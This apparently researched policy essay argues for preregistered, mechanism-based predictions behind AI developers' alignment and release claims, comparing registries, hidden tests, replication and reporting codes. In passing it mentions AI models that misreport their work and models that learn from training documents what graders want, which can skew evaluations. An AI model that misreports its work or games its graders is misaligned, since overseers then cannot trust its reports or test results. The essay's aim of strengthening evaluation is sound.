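Researchers can even register a plan before they know which model they will test. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* registered a rule for choosing models: mid-tier conversational models from four companies, released after the registration, excluding "mini" and "lite" versions. A developer could similarly register "the last version we train before release". This would serve the same purpose as Vaccaro's demand for an exact version, even though it doesn't name one, because it stops the developer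 from picking a version after seeing how each one behaves.

Repeating the whole experiment for every new model would be a heavier burden, because no company will train ten copies of its largest model to test one explanation. A company could run the full plan on a small model, then register only the manipulation check and the two main forecasts for the large one. That would be weaker evidence, because the controls would come from a different model, but it would show if the mechanism had stopped working in the larger model.

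### Vague and timid predictions

Requiring developers to make predictions gives them a reason to choose safe ones that are hard to get wrong. Requiring a number and a range rules out the vaguest predictions, such as "false claims will fall".

Requiring developers to forecast that some failure won't change doesn't stop them from choosing an irrelevant one, such as errors in arithmetic. One remedy is to have them register forecasts for several failures that rival explanations predict would also decrease, and let an outside auditor pick which ones to test after training. Someone would still have to judge whether the listed failures were suitable.

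The penalty for a failed forecast matters as much as the form of the requirement. If a failed forecast could block a release, developers would predict as little as possible. Blocking a release would also be perverse when the model turned out better than predicted, for example if it agreed with false statements less often when its developers had predicted no change. A sensible rule would require developers to publish the forecast and its result and, if the forecast failed, to stop using the explanation behind it as a reason for confidence.

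Navaie, whose proposed code of practice for alignment research includes registration, suggests several ways to catch people who comply only on paper, including random audits of the files behind a paper, a public channel for corrections, and a lottery that selects some safety claims for independent testing. If the lottery picked one claim in ten, a company that made 12 claims would have a 72% chance of having at least one selected, although most claims would still go untested. Navaie accepts that a rich company could produce convincing but empty paperwork.

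### Plans that have to stay private

Publishing a test plan may spoil the test, because companies train models on text from the internet. A later model could learn the prompts from a public registry, or learn what its developers hope to see. The second worry is realistic, since Højmark and colleagues changed how models behaved by training them on documents about what graders and users wanted. Neither problem affects a model that finished training before the plan was published, unless it can search the web during the test.

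Researchers can instead keep the plan private and prove its date. The *Message capacity* team kept its predictions in its own project files with a timestamp and a hash, but outsiders have to trust that the timestamp is accurate. McCaslin and colleagues accept a plan that a company has shared with a credible third party. In their sample wording, before running any tests, a company tells the British and American government institutes for AI testing which results would move a model into a higher risk tier. A third party like these institutes can confirm the date and notice if a company later reveals only some of its plans.

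Some results are dangerous to publish, even if the plan committed to publishing them. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with parts removed, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. A committee with at least one independent member would record who could misuse the material, how plausible and serious the harm would be, and when to reconsider the decision. The public would learn that a restriction existed and who had approved it.

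The risk of publishing dangerous information is smaller for alignment methods than for tests of weapons knowledge. Learning that a model now misreports its work half as often doesn't help anyone cause harm. Studies of how to defeat safeguards are harder to publish safely, so private registration suits them.

### Scher's doubts about a registry

In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Aaron Scher considered a more ambitious scheme, a registry paired with a journal that welcomed negative results. Scher thought it could stop researchers from repeating each other's failures. It might also help future automated researchers, who could use thousands of small studies to forecast how AI systems will behave.

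Scher's list of drawbacks was longer. Readers who doubt a team's competence learn almost nothing from its failure with a technique, so somebody would have to review the entries, and the people best able to do that probably have better uses for their time. Private research would stay outside the registry. Leaving out hazardous research could create visible gaps that lead novices to it, although Scher suspected that this argument was too broad, since it would also apply to any clear map of the field. A researcher who registered a study and then published nothing might also reveal information by staying silent. The registry would need wide support from researchers, and writing up failures might take more effort than the write-ups were worth.

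Scher concluded that the registry didn't seem like a very good idea, given its costs and chances of success. Scher's cheaper alternatives were for prominent researchers to publicly support publishing negative results, and for funders to offer small grants for writing them up.

That verdict seems right for a registry that covers the whole field. It is less persuasive against a rule that covers only the few claims companies use to justify releases. Such a rule would cover private work, because companies would file their plans confidentially. It would not depend on thousands of volunteers, and reviewers would see only dozens of plans a year. The worry about competence remains, but a manipulation check helps by showing whether the training taught the intended skill.

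Since Scher's note, AI models have also made it easier to write up results without adding to the number of expert reviewers. Many more reports could make the shortage of reviewers worse.

### How large the gain might be

The benefit of registration depends partly on how much it reduces false positives, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose companies test 100 methods, of which 20 work, and the tests detect 90% of those. Suppose also that researchers' freedom to choose among analyses gives each useless method a 30% chance of appearing to work. The companies will then announce 18 real successes and 24 false ones, so only 43% of the announced successes will be real. If registration cuts the 30% chance to 5%, they will announce 18 real successes and 4 false ones, so 82% will be real.

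If the chance was only 10% to begin with, the share of real successes would rise from 69% to 82%, a much smaller gain for the same effort. Nobody has measured this chance for alignment research. It also isn't safe to assume that registration would lower it to 5%, because psychologists who merely posted plans reported positive results about as often as those who didn't. A rule that funded registration but not people to check the registered plans might achieve very little.

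### Replication, hidden tests and full reporting

Independent replication can catch errors that registration can't, including leaked test answers and faulty software. It can also test results that nobody predicted. If a sceptical team repeated the error-reporting training and got the same results, most readers would care little whether anyone had predicted them. Navaie suggests that funders spend 5–10% of their safety-research budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims.

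The AI conference NeurIPS has moved in this direction. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* announces that the 2026 meeting will try out an official track for studies that repeat published work. The track welcomes both confirmations and failures, but it covers only claims from leading machine-learning conferences and journals, so it would exclude a safety claim that appears only in a company's own release document. Even if the track covered such claims, replicators would often lack access to the model, and their results would usually arrive after the release.

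Hidden test sets are faster than registered forecasts. An outside body writes the tests, keeps them from both the developers and the model, and runs them once. The developers can't choose a favourable measure because they don't know what the measures are. This is probably better than a registered forecast for finding out only whether a method works. However, a company that may submit repeatedly can keep its best score, and a good score doesn't show why the method worked. Vaccaro also notes that many experiments on AI behaviour have no test set to hide, because researchers write the prompts specially and the experiment is itself the evaluation.

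The remaining alternative is to report every version of the experiment that anyone tried. A complete report is better than a registered plan because readers can see how much the answer depends on each choice. This is practical for prompts and statistical analyses, but not for large training runs. Readers also have to trust that nothing is missing. Automatic logs could help, especially when AI agents run the experiments, because software can record every run as it happens. A log that an auditor could inspect would be better evidence than the pilot history in the invented registration, because that history relies on the developers' honesty.

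None of these alternatives requires developers to say in advance what results their explanation rules out. A replication or hidden test can show that false claims fell and agreement didn't, but not that the developers' proposed mechanism implied this pattern, since they might have explained a different one just as easily. Registration is therefore most useful when a company claims to understand how its method works, and adds less when the company claims only a score.

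### What existing proposals ask for

STREAM comes closest to a rule for company documents. One of its 28 criteria gives a report half a point for stating what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. For the full point, the report must also state whether the company registered its interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. As worded, a truthful "no" would seem to earn the full point too, so STREAM doesn't require companies to register. This is consistent with its scope, since it assesses only how well a company reports its tests.

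Navaie's code goes further. Under it, researchers should register their hypotheses and analysis plans, and the requirements increase with the stakes. Exploratory work needs only clear labels, a list of uncertainties and a statement of conflicts of interest. Ordinary empirical claims need a registration or an analysis plan. Claims that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures also need independent testing, and claims that justify deployment must meet the whole code. But the scoring doesn't quite match these requirements. According to the summary of the scoring rules, a paper can get top marks for transparency and for proportionate claims without registering anything, though top marks for complete reporting require outcomes specified in advance.

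Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to require an inventory of safety claims. Authors would list each claim, the evidence needed to check it, and the exact model version and test conditions. If even a confidential panel couldn't see the evidence, authors could mention the claim as context but couldn't use it to argue that a model is safe to release. The plan would start with five questions on the conference's existing checklist and later add a trial of confidential review for at most five papers a year. None of the five questions covers whether authors predicted their results, though adding this would take only one more line.

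*Evaluation Cards* (2026), another reporting scheme, covers whether an evaluation's developers publicly registered its design, including their rules for choosing and excluding tasks, before they built it. Vaccaro proposes that conferences ask authors whether they registered their study and, if not, why not, and that funders consider making registration a condition of grants.

Unlike the proposal for alignment methods, these registration items don't require naming a mechanism or a failure that should stay the same. STREAM's criteria concern dangerous abilities, for which a threshold matters more than an explanation.

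### Whether anyone had adopted a rule by December 2026

No conference, laboratory, regulator or government accord appears to have required registered mechanistic predictions by early December 2026. Even ordinary pre-registration was still voluntary. The NeurIPS call for replication studies strongly recommends sharing code but doesn't mention registration. A column in the online magazine of AAAI, an association of AI researchers, notes that registered reports are hard to find in the field. *An alignment journal coming soon* says that a new journal for alignment research will lean towards conceptual and theoretical work at first.

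OpenAI registered its forecasts of ChatGPT's behaviour for one study, but not as a matter of policy. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe Anthropic's commitment to publish risk reports and show fuller versions to outside reviewers, and OpenAI's use of external evaluators. Both arrangements let outsiders see more of the evidence, but as described, neither requires the company to predict its results.

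Navaie compared the code with the US government's framework for managing AI risks, an international standard for AI management, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Navaie's code adds duties that none of the three contains, including registered analysis plans.

The American accord of September 2026 doesn't appear to fill the gap. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The six companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

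These auditors could receive private registrations and compare them with the results, but they may not be independent enough. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer.

### A rule only for claims that justify release

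The objections to requiring advance predictions are strongest when the rule would cover all alignment research and weakest when it would cover only the claims companies use to justify releases. A graded rule could be stricter for those claims than for other research, as in the example below.

| What the developer claims | What the rule would require |
|---|---|
| An idea or an early observation | A label saying that the work is exploratory |
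| A method reduced a failure in a research paper's tests | A statement of which results the authors predicted, with registration optional |
| A model is safe enough to release because it passed certain tests | An advance deposit of the tests, thresholds and exclusions with an outside body |
| A model will also behave well in untested conditions because of how its training works | The full registration, including the mechanism, manipulation check, controls and a failure that should not change |

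This requires less of ordinary research papers than Navaie does, because the evidence that unreviewed plans improve results is too weak to justify the paperwork, but it requires more of companies that appeal to a mechanism. A company that doesn't understand its method could still release its model based on test results, as long as it didn't claim to know that the method would work elsewhere.

A regulator could use a test from Vishwarupe and colleagues to decide which claims the rule covers. They check whether a document's abstract, conclusion or policy discussion argues that a model is fit to deploy, is above or below a danger threshold, or has adequate safeguards. A score not used in such an argument is exempt.

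Companies could respond by listing scores in a release document without drawing conclusions, leaving readers to infer that the model is safe. Vishwarupe and colleagues close a similar loophole by including any paper that tests for certain dangerous abilities, whatever its conclusions. A release rule could treat every safety result in a release document as part of the case for release unless the company says otherwise.

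Urgent repairs would need an exemption. If a released model starts giving dangerous medical advice, its developer should fix it immediately and register a proper test of the fix afterwards.

A conference can enforce a rule only on the papers it publishes, so a rule about releases would need a regulator, a government accord or large customers behind it. Navaie explains that companies are unlikely to volunteer because a laboratory that accepts the extra work alone falls behind competitors that don't. The laboratory could recover the cost if governments and other buyers required the same evidence from every supplier.

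An organisation that adopts such a rule could also test it. Navaie proposes that a conference, funder or laboratory apply the code to one group of projects, leave another under existing rules, and register the plan for comparing them. Assigning projects to the two groups at random would give better evidence about registration than the main studies in medicine, psychology and economics have provided.
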